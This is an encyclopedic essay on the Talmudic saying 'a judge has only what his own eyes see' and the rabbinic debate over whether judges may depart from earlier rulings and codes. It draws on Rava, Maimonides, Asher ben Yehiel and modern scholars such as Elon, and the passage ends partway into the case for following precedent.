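# "A judge has only what his own eyes see": independent judgment and precedent in Jewish law

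## The saying in the Talmud and its first meanings

"A judge has only what his own eyes see" (Hebrew: *ein lo la-dayan ela mah she-einav ro'ot*) is a saying about what a judge may base his rulings on. It comes from the Babylonian Talmud, the compilation of rabbinic law and debate that underlies all later Jewish religious law. For centuries rabbis have quoted it to justify departing from earlier authorities' decisions, while other rabbis have held that accepted rulings and codes bind later judges. Jewish law, or halakhah, governs ritual and family life as well as property, so the disagreement affects matters from commercial suits to what a household may eat.

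The saying, seven words in Hebrew, appears in at least three Talmudic discussions, and readers have drawn different claims from it. One is that a judge is responsible only for what he was able to know. Another is that he must rule on the evidence in front of him, not on guesswork. The boldest is that he must rule by his own understanding of the law, even where a predecessor understood it differently. Only this claim bears directly on precedent. Its main Talmudic support is an instruction that Rava, a Babylonian sage of the mid-fourth century, gave to two of his students.

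### The layers of Jewish law

Jewish tradition traces halakhah to the written Torah, the Five Books of Moses, and to an oral interpretation that teachers handed down alongside it. Lamm and Kirschenbaum, in *Freedom and Constraint in the Jewish Judicial Process* (1979), credit the Mishnah, the first written arrangement of the oral material, to Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, who died in 219. Over the next four centuries, scholars in Babylonia and Palestine discussed the Mishnah, and their discussions form the Gemara. The Mishnah and Gemara together make up the Talmud. Each region produced its own version, but the Babylonian one is fuller and more authoritative, and "the Talmud" usually refers to it.

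The anonymous editors of the Gemara often interrupt a story to raise an objection, often by quoting a baraita, a teaching from the Mishnah's era that Rabbi Yehuda did not include in the Mishnah. A baraita generally outranks a later sage's own opinion, so a sage whose conduct conflicts with one needs an explanation.

The geonim, the heads of the Babylonian academies, followed the Talmudic period, from roughly 600 to 1050. The medieval authorities (Hebrew: *rishonim*) came next, until about 1550. They included Maimonides (1135–1204), who wrote a complete code called the Mishneh Torah, and Asher ben Yehiel, whose rulings later codifiers relied on heavily. In the middle of the sixteenth century, Joseph Karo produced the Shulchan Arukh, a code that Jews soon came to use with the glosses of the Polish rabbi Moses Isserles. Historians often treat that code as the border between the medieval authorities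 and later ones.

Codes state the law, usually without much argument. A responsum is a written answer to a question that somebody actually asked, generally with the reasons. The rabbi who writes it is a decisor (*posek* in Hebrew), and much of his work doesn't involve lawsuits.

All sides in the later dispute accept the Talmud, but they disagree about the standing of the geonic rulings, medieval opinions and codes that came after it. Because the saying about the judge's eyes is in the Talmud, none of them can simply reject it, and they can only argue about what it means.

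### The judge who would rather not judge

The saying appears in Sanhedrin, the tractate on courts, on a page (6b) largely about judges who might prefer to avoid giving a verdict. One way to avoid it is to steer the parties toward a settlement. The rabbis debate whether a court should do this, and the Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin 6a-b* (2017) explains that Rabbi Eliezer, son of Rabbi Yosei HaGelili, forbids mediation in all circumstances. A judge might also want to withdraw from a case between a powerful man and a weak one, fearing that the powerful man will take revenge if he loses. According to Dafyomi.co.il's study outline of the page, *Two That Judged a Monetary Case (cont.)*, the sage Resh Lakish rules that the judge may step aside as long as he does not know which way the verdict leans. Once he knows, he has to stay, because the Torah forbids judges to fear any man. A student who sits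 in front of his teacher and sees that the poor party is in the right may not keep quiet either.

The rabbis then warn judges to know whom they are judging, before whom they are judging, and who will call them to account. They cite a speech in which King Jehoshaphat told the judges of Judah that they judged on God's behalf (2 Chronicles 19:6). The rabbis imagine a person who takes this seriously asking why he should get involved in this trouble. They reply with the end of the same verse, that God is "with you in the matter of judgment," and add that a judge has nothing more than what his eyes see (translation from Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Weight of Decisions*).

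In this setting the saying limits a judge's liability. If heaven punished every wrong verdict, no sensible person would sit on a court, and a judge who had already heard the case could not leave. The rabbis therefore limit his responsibility to hearing the witnesses, questioning them, and ruling on what they told him. If they lied well enough to deceive a careful man, the wrong is theirs. The discussion mentions no earlier ruling, and nobody in it disagrees with a predecessor, so a judge who always follows precedent can take the same comfort from the passage as one who never does.

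Simcha Feuerman, a rabbi and psychotherapist, points out in an essay for Nefesh, a network of Orthodox Jewish mental-health professionals, that although a judge is not to blame for what he cannot see, he may not ignore what he does see. Feuerman quotes the Shulchan Arukh on the judge who believes that a suit is fraudulent although the testimony is formally in order. Such a judge may not rule on the testimony and tell himself that the guilt will hang around the witnesses' necks. He must cross-examine them as closely as in a capital case, and if he still suspects fraud, he must withdraw and leave the case to someone else. Lamm and Kirschenbaum add that Asher ben Yehiel and Karo also provide authority for dismissing such a suit.

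### A stain by night and by day

The passage in the tractate Niddah (20b) concerns samples of blood. Under the laws of menstruation, some colours of blood make a woman ritually impure and others do not, and in Talmudic times women brought samples to a sage who could tell the shades apart. This was difficult, and Rabbi Yohanan gave it up because Rabbi Hanina, whom he thought wiser, kept reaching the opposite result. Rav Yehuda stopped after his wife told him that she never brought the sages the first drop, since it was not clean. He saw only what people chose to show him, and he knew that the missing drop might have been the impure one.

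Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, who arranged the Mishnah, once looked at a sample at night and declared it impure. He looked again by daylight and declared it pure. An hour later he declared it impure again and said, "Woe is me, perhaps I have erred."

The editors object to the "perhaps." They first understand him to have reasoned, without looking a third time, that the blood must have been impure while it was moist and had since dried to a harmless colour. A baraita forbids a sage to say that the blood would certainly have been impure had it been moist, so if he reasoned this way, he had plainly erred.

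The saying appears when the story is retold. In the translation in the Steinsaltz Center's *Niddah Daf 20b*, Rabbi Yehuda examined the blood three times because he held that a judge has only what his eyes see. (The Hebrew can also be read as the end of the baraita, in which case a sage should not talk about how the blood looked when moist, but should say that a judge has only what his eyes see.) When Rabbi Yehuda saw in the morning that the colour had changed, he supposed that the blood had been pure all along and that he had misjudged it in poor light. When the colour changed again in front of him, he understood that it was fading, which meant that the redder colour of the night before had been real.

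On either reading, the saying is a rule about evidence. A sage must judge the stain as it looks when he examines it, not as it might once have looked. Yet Rabbi Yehuda's last verdict did depend on how the blood had looked earlier. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, accounts for this by limiting the saying to a case where the sage did not see the blood while it was moist and it had not looked impure to him. A sage who did see it then may use what he saw. A judge may therefore rely on his earlier observations and on what he can infer by comparing observations, but not on speculation about a state of the object that he never observed.

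Rabbi Yehuda also gave little weight to his own earlier verdicts. He overturned himself twice within a day, returning to his first ruling because a third look confirmed it.

Another sage's verdict is treated differently, as a story on the same page shows. Yalta, the wife of the sage Rav Nahman, brought blood to Rabba bar bar Hana, who declared it impure. She then took it to Rav Yitzhak, son of Rav Yehuda, who declared it pure. The editors ask how he could do this, since a baraita teaches that if one sage has ruled something impure, his colleague may not rule it pure. They answer that Rav Yitzhak at first accepted the ruling of impurity, but changed his mind when Yalta told him that Rabba bar bar Hana always declared blood of this colour pure, and that his eye was hurting that day. Later in the discussion the editors add that Rav Yitzhak was relying on his own learning. Rashi explains that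 Rav Yitzhak was sure from the start that the blood was pure, and had held back only out of respect for his colleague.

The Tosafists, the medieval French and German scholars whose notes are printed opposite Rashi's on the Talmud page, concluded more broadly that a sage who relies on what he has learned may permit something even after a colleague has forbidden it. They also thought that the ban on reversing a colleague applies only to the second sage. The person with the question may ask as many sages as she likes, because more asking makes the sages look harder and sometimes the first one was wrong. Commentators had to reconcile the principle that a judge should trust his own eyes with the warning, on the same page, to hesitate before contradicting a colleague who has already looked at the same thing.

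### Conviction against testimony

A stain is a simple kind of evidence, but most disputes depend on people's claims about past events. Jewish law has formal rules for such claims, most importantly the biblical requirement of two witnesses. These rules raise the question of how far a judge may rely on what he himself perceives.

The Talmud records judges who relied a good deal on their own inferences. Dafyomi.co.il's *Judging by Estimation* summarises a case in which a man had left seven pearls, wrapped in a cloth, with Rabbi Miyasha, who died without leaving instructions. A claimant said the pearls were his. Nobody had testified to the deposit, and Rabbi Ami inferred the likely owner from the circumstances. He awarded the pearls to the claimant because people did not think Rabbi Miyasha was rich enough to own them and because the claimant could give an identifying mark. This argument fails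 if the claimant regularly visited the house, since he might have seen another man's deposit there.

Maimonides built a general doctrine on this freedom. According to Lamm and Kirschenbaum, who draw on a 1974 Hebrew University dissertation by C. Heifetz, the doctrine makes the judge's own conviction about the facts the highest standard of proof in civil cases. Witnesses, documents and oaths help him reach a conviction, and once he has one, he may follow it despite contrary testimony. The two-witness rule becomes decisive only when he has little or no conviction of his own. Witnesses must report only what they saw and leave any inference to the judge.

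The Talmudic basis is the rule of *kim li*, Aramaic for "I am certain." It comes from a case in which the law assigned an oath to the defendant, but the judge moved it to the plaintiff because he believed something his own wife had told him. A reader who knew this as the story of Rava and his wife asked the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham how such freedom fits with the elaborate requirements for convicting an accused person. Abraham answered that judges have this freedom only in monetary cases. According to Heifetz, public policy limits the judge's discretion in criminal cases but does not remove it entirely.

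After setting out this doctrine, Maimonides reports in the next paragraph that most courts had agreed to stop using it. The quality of judges had declined, and the courts no longer trusted the average judge to apply the doctrine, so they decided to keep closely to the formal rules of evidence. By his account, nobody had refuted the principle itself.

Lamm and Kirschenbaum still warn against treating the doctrine as if it had no practical force. They quote Solomon ben Adret, a leading authority in Barcelona about a century after Maimonides, who told courts to rule by what they knew to be true even when the rightful party could not bring valid proof. He wrote that no judge should say he relies only on direct testimony and that the rest is the litigant's responsibility. Lamm and Kirschenbaum also concede that not every medieval authority went as far as Maimonides.

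All of this discretion concerns facts. A judge can believe his wife about a litigant's honesty and still apply the law of oaths exactly as his teachers taught it. He is independent of earlier rulings only if his discretion also extends to deciding what the law is.

### What Rava told his students

Rava takes that step in the tractate Bava Batra (130b–131a), at the end of a discussion about how a student should learn law from his teacher. The discussion begins with Rabbi Yohanan ben Beroka's view that a father may leave his whole estate to one of his sons. Two later sages agreed that Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi had sided with him, but they differed over how. Rabbi Zerika reported that Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi had stated the rule, while Rabbi Abba insisted that he had ruled that way in a case. The editors explain that one sage thought a stated principle was the better source of law, and the other preferred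 a decided case.

Rashi's commentary on this tractate breaks off at page 29a, as Hadran's *The Long and Short of It* notes, and his grandson Samuel ben Meir, known as Rashbam, continues from there. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Batra 130a-b* (2017) reports Rashbam's view that a teacher's stated rulings and his decisions in actual cases each have a weakness as sources. A teacher who only states a ruling shows less certainty about it than one who acts on it. But a student who watches his teacher decide a case cannot know all the facts that may have set it apart. The Ritva, a later Spanish commentator, adds that the teacher may have made an exception in that case.

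According to a baraita, one may not derive law from a teacher's statement or conduct unless he says expressly that this is the law for practice. Even then, the student may act on the ruling only "provided that he does not compare," in the translation given in Hadran's *Bava Batra 130*. This condition baffles the Talmud's editors, since the whole of the law works by comparing cases. Rav Ashi resolves the difficulty by confining the condition to injured animals, where the law depends on whether a wound would have killed the animal within a year. Analogy misleads in those cases because a cut on one side of an organ may be fatal when a cut on the other side is not. Comparison remains the ordinary method everywhere else. The Ramah, a medieval Spanish commentator, explains that judges have to reason from one case to the next because no law book can contain every situation that people will meet.

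At this point Rava tells Rav Pappa and Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, how to treat his decisions. My Jewish Learning gives the whole instruction in English. If one of his decisions comes before them and they see an objection to it, they must not tear it up until they have come to see him. If he has a reason, he will tell them, and if he has none, he will withdraw the decision. After his death they must not tear it up, because he might have given them the reason had he been there, but they must not learn any law from it either, because a judge has only what his eyes see.

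A later judge must not destroy Rava's decision, because Rava may have had a good answer to the objection, and must not follow it in a new case, because a judge should rely on his own judgment. These reasons are compatible, since the mere possibility of an answer is enough to protect a finished decision but not to decide the next case. Suppose that Rav Pappa, ten years after Rava's death, comes across an old judgment of Rava's in favour of a plaintiff and notices a Mishnah that seems to contradict it. He cannot reconcile the two, but Rava knew a great deal and may have been able to, so the judgment stands and the plaintiff keeps his money. If a new case of the same kind then arrives, Rav Pappa could follow the old judgment only by relying on a reason that he does not have and can only suppose that Rava had. He would be like the sage who calls a dry stain impure because it might have looked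 different when it was wet.

The wording supports this parallel. In the Aramaic, Rava speaks of his students *seeing* a refutation in his ruling, so when he then mentions what a judge's eyes see, he means a legal argument. The claim about a judge's own understanding of the law rests on this passage, and some English versions state it explicitly. The text that Feuerman quotes for Nefesh adds after the saying, "One must rule according to his own understanding," which is an interpretation and not part of the seven Hebrew words.

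Read strictly, the instruction is narrow. It applies to Rava's own decisions, and a teacher can release his students from his own authority without releasing them from anyone else's. It also applies only to decisions to which the students have an objection. The part about what happens after his death could be read as covering all his rulings, but the reason he gives there, that he might have had an answer, makes sense only if there was an objection. He does not mention rulings that other sages had confirmed or that whole communities had adopted, and the codes did not yet exist.

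Still, Rava gave his students a reason about judges in general, not just his personal permission. If the reason is sound, it holds for a judge reading any dead authority's ruling, and it should hold more easily when that authority was not his own teacher, to whom he would owe special deference. Rava's caution about undoing old decisions also applies generally, because any dead authority might have had an answer that his critic has not thought of. A judge who cites Rava for his freedom in new cases therefore also takes on that caution.

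Medieval readers extended the saying. In fourteenth-century Barcelona, Rabbi Nissim of Gerona wrote in his commentary on this passage that when another case comes before a judge, even one that is alike in all respects, he may deal with it as he sees fit. He gave the saying about the judge's eyes as his reason. In the passage that Lamm and Kirschenbaum quote, he does not require the judge to have first found a flaw in the earlier decision, whereas Rava had asked for an objection.

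## The case for deciding from the sources

The medieval rabbis who defended independent judgment meant that a judge should work out the law from the Talmud, not from his conscience. He should do this even if a respected predecessor had already worked through the Talmud and reached a different answer. Their case depends on separating the law itself from later opinions about it, as Maimonides did in the introduction to his code.

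### What binds everyone

Maimonides held that universally binding authority ended with the completion of the Babylonian Talmud. In the Hebrew text that Sefaria's *Starting in the middle* reproduces, he explains that the Talmud binds every Jew because all Israel agreed to what it contains. All or most of the sages of Israel made its enactments, customs and rulings, and they had received the foundations of the Torah by word of mouth in a chain going back to Moses.

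Maimonides, as translated in *Talmudic Authority* (2024), describes how the Jews scattered to distant lands and islands after Rav Ashi's court had composed the Talmud. Troops made the roads dangerous, and students no longer came to the academies in their thousands. Because no later court could claim to speak for the whole people, he gave later courts less authority. Mark Washofsky, a Reform scholar of Jewish law, explains in *Taking Precedent Seriously* that a ruling or enactment made after the Talmud binds only the communities that adopted it. A court cannot impose its interpretation on another town's court or expect its own successors to follow it. If a gaon explained the law one way and a later court concludes that the Talmud means something else, people should follow whichever view is more persuasive.

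Maimonides also gave the Babylonians' title, "geonim," to scholars from the land of Israel, Spain and France. Washofsky takes this as a quiet refusal to rank the Babylonians above anyone else who wrote after the Talmud.

In *Topics in Halakhic Thought*, Abraham distinguishes formal authority from substantive authority. Someone with formal authority is owed obedience because of who he is, even when he is wrong. The Sanhedrin, the supreme court of ancient Israel, had this kind of authority. An expert has substantive authority, so there is good reason to listen to him because he is probably right. A patient may know that his doctor understands medicine far better than he does and still refuse a treatment if he is convinced that the doctor has made a mistake in his case. For Abraham, even the greatest post-Talmudic scholar has only substantive authority, like the doctor. The exception is a rabbi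 whom a community has taken on as its own, since its members have made something like a contract to obey him.

In practice Maimonides used his freedom sparingly. Washofsky describes his code as conservative in content, though new in arrangement, and finds that most of its law is that of his predecessors. In a passage Washofsky quotes from the commentary on the Mishnah, Maimonides praised the eleventh-century codifier Isaac Alfasi and said he disagreed with him in no more than ten places. A judge can consistently follow nearly everything an expert says while denying any duty to do so, but a historian who looked only at Maimonides' rulings could easily have wrongly concluded that he accepted such a duty.

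### Asher ben Yehiel and the geonic ruling

Asher ben Yehiel, who led the Jews of Germany before settling in Spain, came to a similar position about a century later through a practical question about judicial mistakes. In Talmudic law, a verdict is void if the judge made an error in settled law, such as contradicting a rule stated in the Mishnah. A judge makes an error in weighing opinions if he follows one Talmudic sage when general practice follows another who disagreed. That verdict may stand, although he may have to compensate the loser.

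Washofsky recounts the medieval debate over a judge who contradicts a gaon. One unnamed sage thought that all the law was by then so clear and available that every mistake was an error in settled law. Zerahiah ha-Levi, a twelfth-century scholar in Provence, replied that a verdict is void only if it provably contradicts the Mishnah or the Talmud. His contemporary Abraham ben David, known as Rabad, defended the unnamed sage and even denied that a judge could knowingly depart from a gaon because of his own opinion. Rabad strongly influenced Menahem ha-Meiri, a later Provençal scholar, but Meiri sided with Zerahiah on this point.

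Asher's contribution was to separate the judge who did not know of the geonic ruling from the judge who knew of it and disagreed.

A judge may award a house to the buyer without knowing of a responsum in which a gaon decided such a case for the seller. If he would surely have ruled differently had he known of it, his verdict is void because he missed an argument he would have accepted. The gaon's seniority cannot be the reason, since Asher applies the same test to the writings of scholars in the judge's own generation.

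A judge who had read the responsum beforehand and found it unconvincing has not made the kind of mistake that voids a verdict. Asher allows him to depart from the gaon if he can support his view with proofs that his contemporaries accept. Asher defends this with the saying "Jephthah in his generation is like Samuel in his generation." Jephthah was a rough military leader in the Book of Judges, and Samuel was one of the greatest prophets. Asher takes the comparison to mean that people have only the judge of their own time. That judge may reject or add to anything that the Talmud of Rav Ashi and Ravina does not clearly establish.

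The Talmud uses the saying about Jephthah differently. In the translation on Sefaria, the rabbis conclude from it that once a community has appointed even the least distinguished person as its leader, everyone must obey him as they would the greatest. This rule requires the public to obey Jephthah, but it does not settle whether he may overrule Samuel. Asher must add that Jephthah's authority comes from holding the office now and does not depend on his agreeing with Samuel.

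Maimonides had based that step on Deuteronomy 17:9, which the Talmud quotes in the same discussion and which sends people with a hard case to "the judge who shall be in those days." Sefaria's *Ikar Tosafot Yom Tov on Mishnah Eduyot.1.5*, an abridged commentary on the Mishnah, includes his ruling. If one court derived a law by interpreting the Torah and a later court sees a reason to overturn it, the later court does so and rules as it sees fit, because a person has to follow only the judge of his own days. Maimonides excluded enactments, decrees and customs from this freedom. A court that interprets a text is trying to find out what the law already is, and a later court can try again.

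Asher also argued from the Talmud's own history. Among the amoraim, the sages of the Gemara, later ones disagreed with earlier ones even though earlier sages tend to have the greater reputation. Washofsky reports that Asher inferred from this that every decisor has the same power. Asher did not think later sages were necessarily cleverer, but in a passage that Lamm and Kirschenbaum quote, he explains that their statements carry more weight because they knew the earlier sages' reasoning as well as their own and took it into account when they decided.

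### The judge who picks an authority

Asher attached a condition that excludes many judges. When two great scholars of the past have disagreed, a judge must decide between them by proof from the texts. He may not simply follow whichever he prefers, and Asher calls such a ruling a false judgment.

The name applies even though the verdict has a great authority behind it and may be correct, because the judge in this example has contributed only a preference. He could side with whichever scholar favors the litigant he likes, and cite a respectable source every time. Asher cannot allow this, since he has just argued that a famous name is no substitute for a reason. Someone who believed that authorities bind might reasonably let the judge choose between two of equal rank.

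Asher, as quoted by Washofsky, also says that a judge who studies the matter and still cannot decide must not transfer the disputed property from one litigant to the other, because in a case of doubt it stays with whoever has it. If the judge cannot decide by proof and still rules one way where most scholars would rule the other, he has made an error in weighing opinions.

Suppose a lender sues a guarantor, and two medieval scholars disagree about whether a guarantee in this form is valid. A judge who finds good evidence in the Talmud that it is valid makes the guarantor pay. Another judge, who has read the same passages but cannot tell which scholar was right, leaves the money with the guarantor. The second judge is applying the law of doubt, not siding with the scholar who thought the guarantee invalid. Abraham points out that this doubt comes from the judge's own uncertainty, not from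 the dispute itself, so a judge who has honestly reached a conclusion has no doubt to resolve.

In practice, Washofsky remarks, only decisors with the confidence to decide for themselves have enjoyed the freedom that Asher describes. But a mediocre judge may also be confident. Abraham says that someone who cannot decide from the proofs should not rule against great authorities. He reads the comparison of Jephthah and Samuel as requiring a judge to be competent by the standards of his own generation, even if he is no Samuel, and to hold a developed position that does not keep changing. Elsewhere Abraham acknowledges that the freedom could end in anarchy, and he suggests that rabbinical examinations should test judgment as well as memory. Asher himself requires the proofs to persuade other scholars of the time. This safeguard will stop an eccentric, but it gives less protection where the local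 scholars all defer to the same man or know no more than he does.

A judge who relies on a code still has to learn the sources. My Jewish Learning describes a case that a judge named Mazli'ah had decided from Maimonides' code and that Asher was asked to review. Asher went back to the Talmudic passage on which Maimonides had relied and found that Mazli'ah had misunderstood Maimonides. He wrote that anyone who rules from the code without knowing the Talmud well enough to recognise its sources will make mistakes. He partly blamed Maimonides, complaining in another responsum that Maimonides wrote like a prophet, without giving his arguments.

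Mazli'ah had tried to follow a precedent, and Maimonides may have been right about the law. The decision was still wrong, because a short rule in a code does not show which facts mattered to its author. A judge who knows the Talmudic discussion behind the rule can work out whether it covers the case in front of him. This is perhaps the most practical argument for deciding from the sources, and it should concern even someone who thinks codes are binding.

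Asher's son Judah seems to have gone further. According to a listener's question in Abraham's *Ruling Because “That’s What It Says”*, Judah argued in a responsum that a rabbi should give a ruling because he himself thinks it is the law, not just because Maimonides wrote it. On this view, a judge who follows Maimonides only on his authority rules improperly, even if he understands Maimonides perfectly. Abraham directs the questioner to Judah's responsum 54, which the Talmudic work *Kovetz Shiurim* cites and discusses.

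### The dwarf on the giant's shoulders

In thirteenth-century Italy, a correspondent accused Isaiah di Trani of impropriety for arguing against Isaac of Dampierre, a leading French Tosafist who had died around 1185. Isaiah replied in responsum 62 that he would reject a mistaken position out of hand even if Joshua son of Nun, Moses' own successor, endorsed it (Shnayer Leiman's translation, reprinted in Jewish Link).

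Isaiah calls himself a flea even beside Isaac's students. To explain how he could still correct Isaac, he repeats a parable he had heard from the philosophers. A giant sees farther than a dwarf, but a dwarf on the giant's shoulders sees farther than the giant. In the same way, later scholars master their predecessors' wisdom and build on it, and they owe them whatever they add. The image comes from Bernard of Chartres, a Christian philosopher who died in 1126, and Leiman identifies Isaiah as the first Jew to use it.

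Isaiah needed an explanation like this because the Talmudic rabbis considered themselves inferior to their predecessors. Rabbi Yohanan compared the minds of earlier generations to the wide entrance of a hall in the Temple, and those of his own to the eye of a needle. Anyone who believes this has an obvious reason to defer to earlier scholars. Isaiah accepts the ranking but denies that deference follows from it, since a scholar's understanding depends on the work he can build on as well as on his natural gifts. His argument doesn't support a judge who has not read his predecessors, because that judge lacks both their gifts and the benefit of their work.

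But the parable assumes that the dwarf's eyes are as good as the giant's, only lower down. Rabbi Jacob of Lissa disputed this in the introduction to his *Chavot Daat*, quoted in Sedley's *Dwarves on the Shoulders of Giants*. He compared his generation to chicks that have not yet opened their eyes. Someone with such poor sight, he wrote, cannot see properly even from a height and may take things for their opposite. If the rabbis' remarks about decline concern the power to reason, as the image of the needle's eye suggests, a better position might not make up for the loss.

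Isaac de Leon, a rabbi in Ancona around 1540, made a more modest argument, which he borrowed from the physician and rabbi Solomon Almoli. A later scholar who devotes all his effort to one topic may come to understand it better than greater men who had to cover everything. He can also quickly learn basic principles that his predecessors struggled to discover. Even a less able scholar can have both advantages, although neither guarantees that he is right on a particular question.

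Isaiah's practice was also more cautious than his remark about Joshua suggests. He says he has argued against earlier rabbis only where they had already disagreed, one permitting something and the other forbidding it. Nobody can put mountains on a scale and discount the lighter one, he says, so the only course is to examine both opinions and see which better fits the evidence. Asher gives much the same instruction to a judge faced with two authorities. Isaiah's principle would also let him reject a view that all his predecessors shared, but by his own account he had not used it that way.

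He still assumes that the later scholar has a fair chance of seeing the truth. Nissim of Gerona, who allowed a judge to decide even an identical case afresh, gave a reason in his sermons that does not depend on this assumption. Lamm and Kirschenbaum quote his discussion of a Talmudic story about an oven. Rabbi Eliezer ruled the oven ritually pure, but his colleagues ruled it impure. When his arguments failed, he performed miracles, and then a heavenly voice declared that the law always agreed with him. Rabbi Joshua answered with a verse from Deuteronomy, that the Torah "is not in heaven," and the majority kept to its ruling.

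Nissim concedes that the majority could see that Rabbi Eliezer was closer to the truth. But they had concluded by their own reasoning that the oven was impure, and declaring it pure would have violated the Torah, because God left the decision to the sages of each generation. If Nissim is right, a judge doesn't protect himself by following a dead authority against his own reasoning, because even if the authority is correct, the judge has failed to do what the Torah requires.

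Lamm and Kirschenbaum list medieval writers who rejected the premise, holding that each legal question has one true answer and that the courts, or their majorities, reliably find it. The story also suggests a limit to a judge's independence, since the majority went on to excommunicate Rabbi Eliezer. Nissim's sermon makes the living sages independent of the past but does not extend this to a single judge's relation to his living colleagues.

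### Elon and Roth on binding precedent

Modern scholars have restated the medieval position in terms from comparative law. A binding precedent is an earlier decision that a later judge must follow even if he thinks it wrong. He must consider a persuasive precedent, but he may reject it for good reasons. Menachem Elon, an Israeli Supreme Court justice and historian of Jewish law, concluded that halakhah has only persuasive precedent.

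Elon gave two main reasons, which Lamm and Kirschenbaum summarise. First, Jewish courts never treat a case as finally closed, even for the parties, because new facts or an error found in settled law can reopen it. It would be odd for a verdict to bind strangers more firmly than it binds the parties. Second, Jewish jurists expected that a problem might have more than one just solution. Elon thinks a judge who knows the earlier scholars' reasoning and reasonably reaches a different conclusion has both a right and a duty to follow his own. In a passage Washofsky quotes, Elon adds that Jews have never accepted a code that gives the judge a single unqualified opinion as the law.

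Washofsky offers further evidence for this thesis. Traditional Hebrew has words for a court's decision but none for "precedent," and modern Hebrew speakers had to coin one, *takdim*, for an Israeli legal system that had followed binding precedent since British rule. The missing word is weak evidence, since people can follow a practice for centuries without naming it. Court procedure is better evidence, because Talmudic law does not generally require a court to explain its decision, and without an explanation a later judge can hardly tell which features of the case decided it. But this applies only to unexplained verdicts, since a responsum often gave a later rabbi all the reasoning he needed to treat it as a precedent.

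Washofsky's last support is the theory that the Talmud contains the law and a decisor's ruling is only evidence of it. A judge must consider that evidence but can find it outweighed. Similarly, English lawyers once said that their judges declared the law and did not make it. Earlier cases still matter under this theory. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's entry on decided cases, scholars derived halakhah from them, but they generally did not have the force of binding precedent.

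Joel Roth, a Talmud scholar at the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, gives the saying about the judge's eyes a still larger role in *The Halakhic Process* (1986). Elon derives the judge's independence from the absence of a rule restricting it, whereas Roth treats the judge's discretion as an indispensable systemic principle, meaning a rule about how halakhah itself operates.

Washofsky himself concludes that the thesis is incomplete and quite possibly misleading, because halakhic authorities have treated earlier decisions as a constraint in both theory and practice. Lamm and Kirschenbaum, who accept Elon's conclusion, also find that rabbinical judges have been remarkably loyal to the codes, which they attribute to reverence for earlier generations. These observations are compatible with the claim that Jewish law has no general rule of binding precedent, but they make it much harder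 to maintain that Jewish judges have usually behaved as though they were free of it.

### After the Talmud closed

Asher and Isaiah both appeal to the example of the Talmud's own sages. The appeal looks risky because both also hold that a later judge may not reject the Talmud. If later judges lost the freedom to dispute the Talmud when it was completed, they could also have lost the freedom its sages had to disagree with one another.

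The amoraim were not free to reject everything that came before them, since the teachings of the tannaim, the sages of the Mishnah's era, generally outranked their own opinions. Steinsaltz (2017) notes an exception for Rav, a first-generation amora whom the editors of the Gemara counted as a tanna. Isaiah is right that amoraim sometimes ruled against a particular Mishnah, but an explanation in *Ikar Tosafot Yom Tov* narrows the point. According to one version of the Mishnah's text, later sages could prefer a lone earlier opinion to the majority's only because that opinion was on record, and could not have overturned the majority on their own authority. This limit fits Isaiah's practice of intervening only where his predecessors disagreed, but gives little support to his remark about Joshua.

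The amoraim's position raises a problem for Maimonides too. If a later court may overturn an earlier court's interpretation, why couldn't an amora overturn a tanna's? Joseph Karo, who wrote the Shulchan Arukh and a commentary on Maimonides' code, suggested an answer, which Drisha (2021), an institute for Jewish study, gives in English. He proposed that later generations may have accepted, from the day the Mishnah was complete, that they would not argue with earlier ones, and done the same when the Talmud was complete. On this explanation, scholars had always been free to overturn earlier interpretations, and they twice agreed to give up part of that freedom.

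Asher's comparison holds up better than Isaiah's under this test. He points to later amoraim who disagreed with earlier ones, and both groups lived between the two agreements. Similarly, a medieval judge and a gaon both lived after the second agreement. The judge lacks the standing of the Talmud's sages, but so does the gaon, and nothing in Karo's explanation requires one to follow the other.

Even among the amoraim, the geonic rule that the law follows the later authority applies only from the generation of Rava and his contemporary Abaye. In Sefaria's *Rosh, Bava Metzia 3:10*, Asher objects that Alfasi seems to have misapplied the rule, and insists that in earlier generations the law does not follow a student against his teacher. This limits how far a reader can generalise from the Talmud. It weakens Asher's main argument less, because the rule concerns which side of a dispute later people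 should follow, and a student whose view did not become law had still been free to argue for it.

A historian might object that the closing of the Talmud did not separate earlier authorities from later ones so sharply. According to *Precedents all the way down*, an essay on halakhah as a common-law system, the geonim claimed the power to make enactments that contradicted the Talmud and used it several times, and courts across the diaspora honoured these enactments for centuries. The Jews of the land of Israel, meanwhile, kept their own tradition and their own Talmud. If the geonim had this power, it is harder to treat a gaon as just another reader of a completed Talmud. However, Asher was writing about interpretations, not enactments.

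The essay also describes the Babylonian Talmud's supremacy as a convention that rested on rabbinic consensus. Maimonides and Karo would have described it more reverently, but acceptance was a large part of their explanation too. Abraham relies on Karo's version when he says that only the Talmud kept formal authority after the Sanhedrin was gone. Acceptance is a good reason for a judge to obey the Talmud and not the geonim. It would be an equally good reason to obey a later book if the Jewish people had accepted one in the same way.

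A questioner argued to Abraham that later rabbis rarely disagree with the medieval authorities, so the people must have accepted those authorities too. Abraham answered that the people had accepted the Talmud but not the medieval authorities, since rabbis do still disagree with them, if rarely. Another participant replied that Asher had been defending medieval scholars against the geonim, whose words those scholars had never accepted. If so, Asher's permission may not extend to a judge whose own community has long treated the medieval authorities, or a code based on them, as settled.

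## The case for following earlier rulings

The rabbis who wanted judges to follow their predecessors could cite the same Talmudic page that Asher ben Yehiel was explaining when he allowed judges to rule independently. Sanhedrin 33a deals with what happens when a judge gets the law wrong. The sages therefore had to decide what a judge can be wrong about, and they included the settled practice of other judges.

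### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

The discussion starts from two passages of the Mishnah that seem to conflict. Under the first, a court may reverse its judgment in a monetary case, whichever side that helps. Under the second, when a judge has cleared someone who owed money or ordered someone who did not to pay, his verdict stands and he must pay for the mistake himself unless he is a recognised expert. Haim Shapira (2022), in a Hebrew article on judicial discretion in the Talmud, sets out four attempts to reconcile the passages. Rav Sheshet took the first passage to concern an error in settled law and the second an error in weighing opinions, and later codifiers adopted his distinction.

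Suppose a judge orders a tenant to pay for a new roof. If a Mishnah puts that cost on the landlord, the order is void and the tenant gets his money back. If instead two Talmudic sages disagreed about roofs, and the judge followed the one other judges do not follow, the landlord keeps the money and the judge must repay the tenant. The codifiers, beginning with Alfasi, limited this liability to a judge who had personally taken the property from one party and handed it to the other.

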